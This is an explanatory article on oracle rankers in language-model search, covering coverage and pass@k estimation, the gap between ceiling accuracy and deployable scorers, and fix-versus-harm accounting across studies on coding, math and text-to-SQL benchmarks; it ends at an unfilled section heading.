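# Oracle rankers in language-model search: what ground-truth scoring shows and why deployed scorers fall short of it

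## What an oracle ranker is and what it replaces

An oracle ranker is a scorer that ranks a language model's candidate answers by comparing them with the correct answer. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so asking the same question five times can produce five different answers, some right and some wrong. Researchers use an oracle ranker to find out how well a system would do if it always returned the best answer it had produced. Nobody can run one on a new problem, because it needs the correct answer in advance. In an experiment, it replaces the scorer that a working system would have to use, whether that is a vote among the answers, a test, or another model that grades them.

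### Generate, score, return

In language-model search, a system generates candidates, scores them and returns one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and traced success to two properties: coverage (at least one sample is correct) and precision (the system can identify a correct sample).

The outputs a model generates for one problem form that problem's candidate pool. A selector returns one member of the pool unchanged, so it cannot return an answer the model never produced, as *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) points out. In repair, by contrast, a model rewrites a candidate and may add something new to the pool. The simplest selection method is best-of-N, which generates N candidates and returns the one with the highest score.

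A reward model is a scorer trained on examples to give each candidate a numerical score for quality or correctness, while a verifier accepts or rejects each candidate separately. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) distinguish ranking from verification in this way in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, though they note that people often call reward models verifiers too.

Any scorer that works without the correct answer is deployable. Keeping the answer out of an experiment takes care, because benchmark files usually store it next to the problem. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) uses a strict protocol that freezes the candidate pool, removes reference answers and correctness flags, runs every selector on the same stripped copy, and reattaches the grades only after each selector has chosen.

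### Five candidates for one problem

Suppose a model is asked for the smallest whole number greater than 1 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, 5 and 6. The answer is 61, because 60 is the smallest positive number divisible by all three. The problem includes a visible test that checks a proposed number's remainders, but not whether a smaller number would also work. The model produces five candidates.

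| Candidate | Answer | Reward model's score | Visible test | Official grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0.58 | fail | wrong |
| 2 | 121 | 0.71 | pass | wrong |
| 3 | 61 | 0.66 | pass | correct |
| 4 | 121 | 0.69 | pass | wrong |
| 5 | 21 | 0.83 | fail | wrong |

The first-sample baseline does no search at all. It returns candidate 1, and 31 is wrong because it leaves 3 when divided by 4.

A majority vote returns candidate 2, because two candidates multiplied 4, 5 and 6 together and added 1, so 121 gets two votes and each other answer gets one. The reward model returns candidate 5, perhaps because its working reads well, although its answer, 21, fails on division by 6. The visible test rejects candidates 1 and 5 and accepts the other three. If the system picks the earliest candidate that passes, it returns candidate 2 again. Its answer, 121, is a false positive, a wrong candidate that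 a verifier accepts. If candidate 3 had come before candidate 2, the system would have returned the right answer using the same test.

The oracle ranker compares each answer with 61 and returns candidate 3. If candidate 3 is removed from the pool, the oracle ranker also fails.

For this puzzle, a programmer could write a better test that also tries every smaller number. It would accept only 61, matching the oracle without an answer key. Some fields have such a checker for every problem. A proof checker, which goes through a formal proof line by line, works even on new theorems. Stroebl and colleagues class it as an oracle verifier because it has no false positives, but they note that most domains have nothing comparable.

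### Measuring a scorer against the oracle

The ceiling is the best result that any selector could reach on a given pool. Where each answer either passes or fails, the ceiling equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct. Papers also call this pass@k, and the next section gives the formula for estimating it. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports results for pools of 32 samples from a small model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time, a majority vote 45.5%, and a perfect verifier 77.2%, which is the coverage of those pools.

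Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, measures how close deployable scorers come to the oracle's accuracy. Hu had the model Qwen3.6-35B write five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with each of three random seeds. Every selector chose from the same 2,888 pools of programs. The first program was correct in 72.33% of the pools. Selecting with the tests that accompany the problem statement, the counterpart of the visible test above, yielded a correct program in 80.47%.

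| Quantity | Definition | Value for the visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Best result any selector could reach on the pool | 84.07% |
| Oracle gap | Ceiling minus the baseline, here the first sample | 11.74 points |
| Selection gap | Ceiling minus the deployable scorer's accuracy | 3.60 points |
| Net capture | Scorer's gain over the baseline, divided by the oracle gap | 69% |
| Harm | Correct baseline answers that the scorer replaced with wrong ones | 0 of 2,089 |

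Harm needs its own row because an accuracy figure can hide it. If candidates 1 and 3 in the puzzle had come in the opposite order, the baseline would have been right, but the vote would still have returned 121. When Hu asked a language model of the same family to pick the best program, it picked a correct one in 199 pools where the first sample was wrong and a wrong one in 98 pools where the first sample was right, for a net capture of about 30%. *Verification Beats Voting* calls these outcomes fixes and breaks, and reports both counts instead of only their difference.

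### Why replace the scorer with a perfect one

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Allen Newell borrowed the term from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. A search needs some way to choose among its samples, so researchers replace the scorer instead of just removing it. They can measure how much the scorer helps by comparing it with a crude substitute, such as always returning the first sample, and how much its mistakes hurt the results by comparing it with a perfect scorer.

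The same method works on other parts of a system. *SANA* (Wijaya, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions from large collections of data files. It replaces the planning, file search and data analysis with ideal versions, one at a time. Ideal analysis raised the score by up to 24.1%. Ideal search raised it by 13–14% on a collection of about 40 million files, and by far less on a small one.

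A perfect scorer fails only when the pool contains no good candidate, so any failure that disappears when an oracle replaces the deployed scorer was a selection error. In Hu's counts, selection by visible tests chose a wrong program in 564 of the 2,888 pools. Of those 564 pools, 460 contained no correct program, and 104 contained one that was not selected. More than four-fifths of the remaining errors therefore required a better generator or more samples, and a better scorer could have helped only with the rest. The language-model selector failed on the same 460 pools and on 238 others that did contain a correct program, so improving the scorer looks considerably more worthwhile in that case.

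The split depends on the candidate pool and can change with it. In speech recognition, *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) describes one sampling setting that flattened the probabilities of the candidate transcripts. Halving it cut the oracle gap, measured as a share of the baseline's errors, from 26.2% to 2.6%, while the number of distinct candidates per utterance barely changed (15.5 against 16.0). A small oracle gap can therefore result from poor generator settings, even when the model could have produced better candidates.

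### Beam search and the n-best list

The practice began with beam search, in which a model extends several partial outputs at once and keeps only the most probable few after each step. The number it keeps is the beam size. The search produces a ranked list of outputs, called the n-best list, with the model's own probability as the scorer. It normally returns the top entry, or one-best. Speech researchers wanted to know whether the list contained a better transcript than the top one. *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling*, from 2000, defines the "oracle" word error rate as the error rate of the listed transcript with the fewest errors, and notes that this rate falls as the list grows.

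By 2016, researchers were using the oracle error rate to diagnose what limited a system's accuracy. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), from Microsoft's speech group, reported an oracle error rate of 2.7% for lists of 500 transcripts of telephone conversations, while the complete system's error rate was 5.8%. The paper concluded that the search was not limiting accuracy, because the lists already contained good transcripts.

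In the same year, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2016) trained a network to put shuffled sentences back in order (*End-to-End Neural Sentence Ordering Using Pointer Network*). On abstracts of scientific papers, its first choice was exactly right 40.44% of the time. The beam contained the right order 69.03% of the time at size 8 and 82.78% at size 64. They inferred that a reranking model could improve results a lot.

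Their evidence is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The abstracts average only about five sentences, and Gong and colleagues saw that this might explain the high figures, so they also tested picture stories of exactly five sentences. There, the first choice was right 12.34% of the time, and the beam of 64 contained the right order 94.01% of the time. Much of the gap between the first choice and the beam comes from how few orders are possible, since five sentences have only 120, and 64 of them picked at random would include the right one 53% of the time.

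Text-to-SQL is a cleaner case because a database query can go wrong in far more ways. The task is to translate an English question into SQL, the standard database language. In *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-to-SQL Systems*, Zeng, Parthasarathi and Hakkani-Tur (2022) ran three sizes of the language model T5 on 1,034 questions from the Spider benchmark. They graded each query by exact match, which compares its clauses with those of a reference query, and by execution, which compares the results the two queries return.

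| Query returned (exact match / execution, %) | T5-Base | T5-Large | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-best, beam 10 | 67.1 / 68.3 | 75.1 / 79.4 | 75.6 / 79.3 |
| Oracle, beam 10 | 74.7 / 75.5 | 82.8 / 87.1 | 85.2 / 87.3 |
| Oracle, beam 15 | 75.4 / 76.6 | 82.9 / 87.6 | 86.2 / 87.9 |
| Oracle, beam 20 | 76.1 / 77.6 | 83.5 / 88.0 | 86.3 / 88.0 |
| Oracle, beam 25 | 76.5 / 78.3 | 83.8 / 88.0 | 86.8 / 88.8 |
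| Deployable rerankers, beam 10 | 67.9 / 70.4 | 76.1 / 81.9 | 76.4 / 80.6 |

Widening the beam from 4 to 25 barely changed the exact-match accuracy of T5-Large's top query, which went from 74.8% to 74.7%. Zeng and colleagues took this to mean that few errors came from the search missing a query that the model would have scored higher. The larger problem was that the model ranked wrong queries above correct ones in the list. At a beam size of 10, an oracle would have recovered 7.7 points on either accuracy measure. No ranker could have fixed the errors on 23 questions, where the top query was invalid SQL and nothing else in the list would have raised the score.

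They then built two rerankers that could run without the reference query. One predicts which clauses the question requires and ranks queries that contain them higher. The other checks the names and values in a query against the database. Together, the rerankers added 1.0 point on exact match and 2.5 on execution with T5-Large, a net capture of 13% and 32% respectively.

### Three uses of the correct answer

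Studies of language models still use the word "oracle", but more broadly. In everything described so far, the oracle uses the correct answer to choose among finished outputs. It doesn't change the pool of outputs, so its result is the upper limit for any selector working on that pool.

In other studies, the correct answer guides the search or determines when it stops. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, used it to score unfinished plans as well as finished ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reproduced earlier experiments that used it to decide when a model should stop revising. An oracle used in these ways affects which candidates the system generates, so its result is not an upper bound on what a ranker could achieve with the candidates the system would have generated without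 it.

"Oracle" can also describe adding the correct item to the list before ranking starts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) calls this the "oracle-candidate setting". The experimenters add the target to every candidate set, so coverage is always 100% and the test measures only scoring, which is done by an ordinary scorer. Wang (2026) uses both senses in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*. Wang's oracle reranker puts the items that a shop's retrieval system actually found into perfect order. The oracle protocol that Wang criticises inserts the item the customer went on to choose, which overstated realistic performance by 92–95% on three Amazon datasets.

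A developer who reads an oracle figure therefore has to check how the experiment used the correct answer. Even where it was used only to choose among finished outputs, deployable scorers, which have no answer key, have kept very different shares of the gain. Hu's visible tests kept 69%, while the text-to-SQL rerankers kept between 8% and 32%, depending on the model and the grade.

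## How the ceiling is calculated from a set of candidates

### The bound and its conditions

No selector can beat an oracle ranker on the same pool. The proof takes two lines:

- On each problem, a selector returns one of the candidates, so it can be correct only if some candidate is correct.
- Averaged over all problems, its accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of problems with a correct candidate, which is coverage.

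Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, write this in symbols and note that it doesn't assume the candidates are independent. Five near-copies of one program still have a ceiling, though probably a lower one than five unrelated programs. The argument also works for tasks with partial credit, where the ceiling is the average of the best score in each pool.

The bound holds only under three conditions. The selector and the oracle must choose from the same pool, because a selector with fresh samples may get a correct answer on a problem where the oracle had none. Their choices must be graded by the same rule, because a different rule can move the ceiling, as it did in the text-to-SQL experiments. The selector must also return its candidate unedited.

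Repair breaks that last condition, and so does synthesis, which combines parts of several candidates into a new one. Either can produce a correct answer from a pool of wrong ones. Tomihari and Ichikawa built a system in which a model criticises the five programs in each pool. When the pool looks unreliable, it writes up to three more: a repair of the best program, a repair of the runner-up and a fresh attempt. It then chooses between these and the original winner. They tested it on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. A selector could not have solved the problems on which all five original programs were wrong. With Gemma 4 31B, there were 117 such problems, and the system solved 18 of them. With Qwen3-32B, it solved 7 of 215.

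The system's total score still did not exceed the ceiling. With Gemma, it failed on 18 other problems where the original pool did contain a correct program, so it solved 938 problems, the same number an oracle ranker would have. With Qwen, it solved 839 against the oracle's 840. A system that edits candidates can match the ceiling despite making many selection errors, so its distance from the ceiling is a poor measure of how well it selects.

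### Estimating coverage with spare samples

For existing pools, researchers can find the ceiling by counting the problems whose pool contains a correct answer. They usually want to know, more generally, how often a new pool of k samples would contain one. Drawing a single pool of k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate, because each problem counts as a complete success or a complete failure depending on which samples happen to be drawn.

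Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, reduced the noise by drawing more samples than they needed. They generated N samples per problem, counted the number c that were correct, and estimated

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample pools that contain only wrong samples. Averaging the result over all problems gives coverage.

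Suppose a model produces 10 samples for a problem, 2 of them correct, and the pool size is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five samples, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them use only the eight wrong ones. The estimated ceiling is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments. Each of the 252 smaller pools is a fair draw of five samples from the model, so each has the right probability of containing a correct answer. Averaging all 252 keeps that expected value and removes much of the noise. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples and values of k up to 100. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, so their code avoids such large numbers by computing the fraction as a product of simple terms. In the example, that product is (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10).

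Chen and colleagues show that calculating the ceiling as 1 − (1 − 0.2)^k, using the observed success rate of 2/10, gives an estimate that is biased low. The formula treats the ten samples as if the same one could be drawn twice, which makes a pool of five less varied than a real one.

| Pool size k | Unbiased estimate (N = 10, c = 2) | Shortcut, 1 − 0.8^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.360 |
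| 5 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 8 | 0.978 | 0.832 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.893 |

The last row also shows a weakness of the unbiased estimator. When k equals N, there is only one possible pool, so the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, concludes that drawing two to four times k samples makes the estimate stable enough. The formula is undefined for k larger than N.

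The samples must also be interchangeable, meaning that any k of them could just as well have been the first k. Independent samples meet this condition. It fails for n-best lists, because beam search produces the entries jointly and in ranked order, and for attempts in which the model learns from earlier failures.

### When the candidates are models

Some studies calculate an oracle for choosing among models instead of among finished answers. This calculation has its own bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If five identical models each have a 50% chance of solving a problem and each tries it 16 times, the luckiest will typically succeed about 10 times. An oracle that picks the model with the highest measured success rate will then appear to have found a better model.

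Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) measured the effect in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. They trained five copies of a vision-language model, changing only the random seed, and collected 16 responses from each copy on 240 geometry problems. They use "coverage" differently, to mean the share of problems on which a model's success rate reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 10%, picking the best copy for each problem appeared to beat the best single copy by 11.3 percentage points. They then shuffled the graded responses among the five copies, which erased any real differences, and the gap still averaged 9.6 points. With 64 fresh responses per copy, the apparent gap fell to 5.8 points, of which shuffling reproduced 4.7.

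Most of the apparent gain was noise. There may still be small real differences between the copies, since the tests detected a true gap of about 5 points only half the time with 16 responses. A ceiling on finished answers doesn't have this problem, because the oracle returns the same answer whose grade it looked up, so no later trial can turn out worse.

### Uneven difficulty

If a model answers a problem correctly with probability s, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)^k, so coverage on that problem is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Using a benchmark's average accuracy as s overestimates the benchmark's coverage unless every problem is equally hard.

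The simplest counterexample is a benchmark where the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. The average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts 99.9% coverage with ten samples. The real coverage is 50%, however many samples the model draws. The table compares this benchmark with two others that have the same average.

| Samples | Every problem at 50% | Success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Half always solved, half never |
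|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 83.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 50% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.0% | 50% |

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the general result using Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a curved function to the function of the average. The table's extremes show why it holds. Raising one problem's success rate from 50% to 100% hardly helps a pool of ten, which would almost certainly have contained a correct answer anyway. Lowering another problem's rate from 50% to zero means its pool never contains one, so coverage falls even though the average success rate stays the same.

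The error can be large on real data. Bay and Yearick reanalysed the samples that Brown and colleagues released for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 27% of attempts on average. From that average, the formula predicts that fewer than one problem in a trillion would have no correct answer among 100 samples. Actual coverage was 82.9%, so about one problem in six had none.

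Similarity between a model's attempts at the same problem could also reduce coverage, but Bay and Yearick found almost no such similarity. In five sessions of 256 attempts per problem with a smaller Llama model, each problem's success rate varied between sessions barely more than chance would produce, so uneven difficulty across problems explained the whole reduction in coverage in those data.

It also determines how quickly coverage rises. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with each attempt. Across a benchmark, the share of problems missed often falls much more slowly. In the evenly spread column above, that share is exactly 1/(k + 1), so cutting it to a tenth takes about ten times as many samples. This is a power law, a relationship in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another.

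*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns for the Pythia family of models on the same 128 MATH problems. As the number of attempts grew, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law when averaged across problems. After k attempts, a model has probably solved nearly every problem on which its success rate is well above 1/k. Most of the problems it still hasn't solved have lower success rates, and the number of such problems determines how quickly the average failure rate falls.

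Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero, then the negative logarithm of coverage shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), where k is the number of samples. Once coverage is high, this quantity is close to the share of misses. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. If success rates are spread evenly near zero, b = 1. If b is 0.5, because more problems are nearly impossible for the model, halving the misses takes four times as many samples. The power law does not hold without this tail of hard problems. They give the example of attempts to jailbreak Llama 3 8B, or get it to comply with harmful requests. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

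Because the curve is regular, people extrapolate it to values of k that nobody has sampled. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the usual method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms, is unreliable, because the points on the line come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and because the power law may appear only at values of k beyond the data. They instead fitted a distribution of problem difficulty and allocated more of the sampling budget to the hardest problems. Their predictions, checked against 10,000 real samples per problem, were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods in every case they tested. Even so, a small experiment gives little information about the problems that matter most for large k, because after 100 failures a problem that the model solves once in 10,000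 attempts looks the same as one it can never solve.

### Up to 10,000 samples per problem

In 2024, Brown and colleagues carried out the founding large-scale study of coverage on five tasks: school-level word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F-MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite). They drew 10,000 samples per problem on the first four and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long exchange between the model and code-editing tools.

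| Task | Model | Coverage, 1 sample | Coverage, largest pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27% | 98.44% (10,000) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| CodeContests | Pythia, all sizes | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

The 56% result on SWE-bench attracted attention because the best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% of the issues in one attempt. The comparison favors repeated sampling because the 56% is an oracle ranker's score, while the 43% system had to commit to one answer. The 56% counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own grading tests, some of which turned out to be faulty. A developer with a newly reported bug would seldom have a finished set of tests for the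 fix.

Brown and colleagues also measured how well deployable scorers chose among the same samples on GSM8K and MATH, which have no automatic checker. They tried a majority vote, the highest reward-model score, and a vote weighted by reward-model scores. For each pool size, they averaged the results over 100 random subsets of the samples, so the scorers and the oracle were compared on the same pools.

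| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Best vote or reward-model result | 40.50% | 41.41% |
| Selection gap | 42.4 points | 57.0 points |

A hundredfold increase in samples raised the ceiling by 15.5 points and the best deployable result by 0.9. The MATH subset had only 128 problems, so 0.9 points is about one problem. Net capture, the share of the ceiling's gain over the 27% single-sample average that the best deployable method achieved, fell from about 24% to 20%. A vote could not use the extra correct answers partly because answers that are rare in a pool don't change its most common answer.

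The models in this study are now old. Tomihari and Ichikawa report that Gemma 4 31B scores 98.6% on MATH-500, another subset of the same benchmark, with a single sample and thinking mode off. Llama-3-8B needed 10,000 samples and an answer key to reach a similar score. The distinction between producing a correct answer and identifying it among the samples still matters on the harder benchmarks that have replaced MATH.

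### What low and high ceilings show

A low ceiling is strong evidence because it limits every selector, including ones that nobody has invented yet. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight patches for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software repairs. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. An oracle choosing among the eight would have solved 79.0%, and the paper's selector, which used language models to reject bad patches and compare the rest in pairs, solved 76.4%. A better selector could therefore add at most 2.6 points on those pools. Of the tasks the selector failed, 89% had no correct patch among the eight.

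This conclusion applies to the pools in the experiment, not to the model in general. More samples can raise the ceiling, and so can different settings, as in the speech-recognition example. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Chen and colleagues found that, for one of the smaller Codex models, a temperature of 0.2 worked best for a single sample and 0.8 worked best for a pool of 100, where variety matters more.

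A high ceiling is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that good candidates exist. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that coverage alone guarantees nothing about selection, using a case like the following. A question has ten possible answers, nine of them acceptable, and the system has no information about which one is wrong. The model picks answers at random, so a single answer is acceptable 90% of the time and a pool of two contains an acceptable one 99% of the time. But the samples look the same whichever answer is wrong, so any selector will average 90%. Larger pools raise the ceiling towards 100% without improving that average.

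Their experiments show the same problem in practice. Pools of patches from a different model, Qwen3.6-27B, had a ceiling of 79.2%, almost identical to that of the GPT-5.4 nano pools, but the selector solved only 67.0% of the tasks with them. When it also had access to the code repository, it solved 69.6%, with the same patches and the same ceiling. A developer could not have known from the ceiling which of these results to expect.

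The Codex paper drew too strong a conclusion from a high ceiling. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, with one sample, and produced at least one correct program for 77.5% with 100 samples. Chen and colleagues took the second figure to suggest that a heuristic ranking could pick out accurate programs. Their own heuristic, which chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, reached 44.5%. That result, rather than the 77.5%, supports their suggestion. The gain is useful, but it amounts to a net capture of 17%.

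### Why a ceiling needs its k and its cost

With enough samples, coverage can approach 100% even for a model that is almost always wrong. If the model gives some correct answer to each problem a nonzero probability, the chance of missing it every time shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows. A program that typed random characters would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples, and Brown and colleagues note that the same is true of any model that assigns a nonzero probability to every sequence.

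As the number of samples grows, coverage approaches the share of problems on which the model has a nonzero chance of success. Sampling settings can reduce that chance to zero. Chen and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so the model can never produce an answer that depends on a discarded token.

In practice, the size of the probability matters more than whether it is zero. If each attempt has a small probability p of success, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts. For a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries, that is 30,000 attempts. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 samples per problem, and at that budget it makes no difference whether their true success rate was zero or tiny. A curve that levels off is ambiguous in the same way. Doubling the pools of GPT-5.4 nano patches from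 8 to 16 raised the ceiling only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues treat this as a sign of diminishing returns, not as a measurement of how many tasks the model cannot solve.

A ceiling is nearly meaningless without k, the number of samples it was calculated from, and reporting it at only one k can still mislead. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model trains on problems that a program can grade. It reports coverage at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 because the trained model can have higher coverage than the original at k = 1 but lower coverage at k = 256.

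A comparison between models can also depend on how much computation or money each attempt takes. When Brown and colleagues gave two Llama-3 models the same amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on MATH and GSM8K because it could make more attempts. On CodeContests, the larger model was almost always the better choice. An attempt at a SWE-bench Lite issue with DeepSeek's model cost $0.0072 at 2024 prices. Five attempts per issue covered 29.62% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39. At DeepSeek's rate, the 250 attempts per issue behind the 56% figure would cost about $540, or $1.80 per issue.

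Those prices cover only generating the candidates, because the oracle's choice is free in an experiment. A working system also has to pay for its scorer. Sunkaraneni and colleagues reached 75.48% on SWE-bench Verified at $0.97 per task when their selector compared each pair of surviving patches once, and 76.16% at $1.10 when it compared each pair three times.

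## How a deployable scorer falls short of the ceiling

### Coverage and selection accuracy

A selector returns a correct answer only when the pool contains one and the selector picks it. Its accuracy is therefore a product:

accuracy = coverage × selection accuracy

Selection accuracy is how often the selector returns a correct candidate when the pool contains one. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Correct but Unselectable* that the equation is exact for any selector that returns candidates unedited.

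*GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage and selection accuracy for a system that answers questions about data tables. Several agents each write and run a Python program, and language-model judges choose among the results. Of 263 pools of results, 204 contained a correct one (77.6% coverage), and the judges picked a correct one from 176 of those (86.3% selection accuracy), giving an overall accuracy of 66.9%. In the other 28 pools with a correct result, the judges chose a wrong one 17 times and rejected the whole pool 11 times.

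A fixed budget forces a trade-off between coverage and selection accuracy. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) gives an invented example with a budget of 12 units, where generating a candidate uses 1 unit and each candidate has a 20% chance of being correct. One scorer uses 0.1 units per candidate and has a selection accuracy of 65%. The budget then allows ten candidates, so coverage is 89.3% and overall accuracy is 58.0%. A better scorer uses 0.8 units per candidate and has a selection accuracy of 95%. The budget then allows only six candidates, which lowers coverage to 73.8%, but overall accuracy rises to 70.1%.

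Emadi also warns against multiplying average coverage by average selection accuracy when the averages mix different kinds of problem. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 100% coverage and 90% selection accuracy, and the other half are hard, with 20% and 30%. Accuracy is 90% on the easy half and 6% on the hard half, or 48% overall. Average coverage and average selection accuracy are both 60%, and their product is only 36%. The correct selection accuracy, measured over all pools that contain a correct candidate, is 80%, because most of those pools come from easy problems.

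Selection accuracy can be low even when the scorer judges well. Ma and colleagues found that systems also lose correct candidates because of their format, for example when an answer gives a number where the software expects a choice letter. They wrote rules that repair and clean up candidates before they reach an unchanged selector. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 5.6% to 19.2%. Some repairs use the generator to finish an incomplete answer, so new content may account for part of that gain. On MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice benchmark, the repairs raised coverage but lowered accuracy by 0.85 points, so selection accuracy must have fallen.

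### Fixes, harms and missing signals

Selection accuracy gives a scorer the same credit for keeping a correct first sample as for finding a correct answer that the first sample missed. Hu separates the two cases:

gain = P(recoverable and signal defined) × q − P(baseline correct and signal defined) × h

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Gain | The scorer's accuracy minus the baseline's |
| P | Share of all problems |
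| Recoverable | The baseline answer is wrong, but another candidate in the pool is correct |
| Signal defined | The scorer produced usable evidence, such as a test that ran or a model's reply that the software could read |
| q | Share of recoverable problems with a signal on which the scorer picks a correct candidate |
| h | Share of problems with a correct baseline and a signal on which the scorer picks a wrong candidate |

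The share of recoverable problems is the oracle gap. The formula is exact because no other problems can change the accuracy. Without a signal, the system returns the baseline answer, and if every candidate is wrong, the choice makes no difference. A scorer that seldom has a signal will therefore correct few answers but also do little harm.

Hu also reports fixes as a share of all recoverable problems and harms as a share of all baseline-correct problems, whether or not there was a signal. On the LiveCodeBench pools, 11.74% of problems were recoverable. A selector that was a language model from the generator's own family fixed 58.7% of them, adding 6.89 percentage points. The first sample was correct on 72.33% of problems, and the selector broke 4.69% of those, subtracting 3.39 points. The net gain was 3.50 points.

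### Four scorers on the same programs

Hu compared four deployable scorers on the same 2,888 pools. Two are language models that pick a program. One is the same-family selector just described, and the other, the cross-model selector, is a smaller model from another family. The third scorer runs the visible tests, and the fourth runs tests that the generator wrote.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Fixed | Harmed | Signal available | Agreement with official grades (MCC) |
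|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 72.33% | – | – | – | – |
| Cross-model selector | 74.31% | 175 | 118 | 100% | not measured |
| Generated tests | 75.03% | 80 | 2 | 35.77% | 0.248 |
| Same-family selector | 75.83% | 199 | 98 | 99.68% | not measured |
| Visible tests | 80.47% | 235 | 0 | 85.66% | 0.825 |
| Oracle | 84.07% | 339 | 0 | – | – |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when verdicts match the grades perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated to them. Hu calculated it for the two kinds of test by comparing their verdicts on 14,440 programs with the official grades. The availability figures come from a slightly larger set of runs, and those for the cross-model selector cover only runs with surviving records.

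The visible tests agreed with the official grade on 92.98% of programs, and the generated tests agreed on 53.05%. About 72% of first samples were correct, so a scorer that accepted every program would probably have agreed with the official grades more often than the generated tests did.

The generated tests usually gave the system no basis for choosing a program. The model produced tests for 77.22% of problems, but at least one program passed them on only 35.77%. More than four-fifths of the pools contained a correct program, so the tests must often have rejected every correct one. When no program passed, the system returned the first sample. This partly explains why harm was low, since in those cases the scorer could not replace a correct first sample with a wrong one.

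Hu had predicted that generated tests would beat language-model selectors. They beat the cross-model selector but finished 0.80 points behind the same-family one, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −0.38 to 2.01). The same-family selector fixed 119 more answers than the tests did but also broke 96 more, so the tests are the better choice if breaking a correct answer does more than about 1.24 times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good. Broken answers may well matter that much to a developer updating a product that people already rely on. They matter less in a new product, because its users never see the first sample.

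The visible tests never led the selector to replace a correct first sample with a wrong one, but overlap with the official tests may guarantee that result. If the official tests include the visible ones, a correct first sample always passes the visible tests, and a selector that keeps the first passing program will keep it. Hu checked for overlap on only 50 of the 1,055 problems and describes the visible tests as a partial oracle rather than a fully deployable scorer. The study has a single author, and almost all its pools came from one model. Another generator could change the size of the differences between scorers, and perhaps the order of the middle three.

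### Two summaries that flatter a scorer

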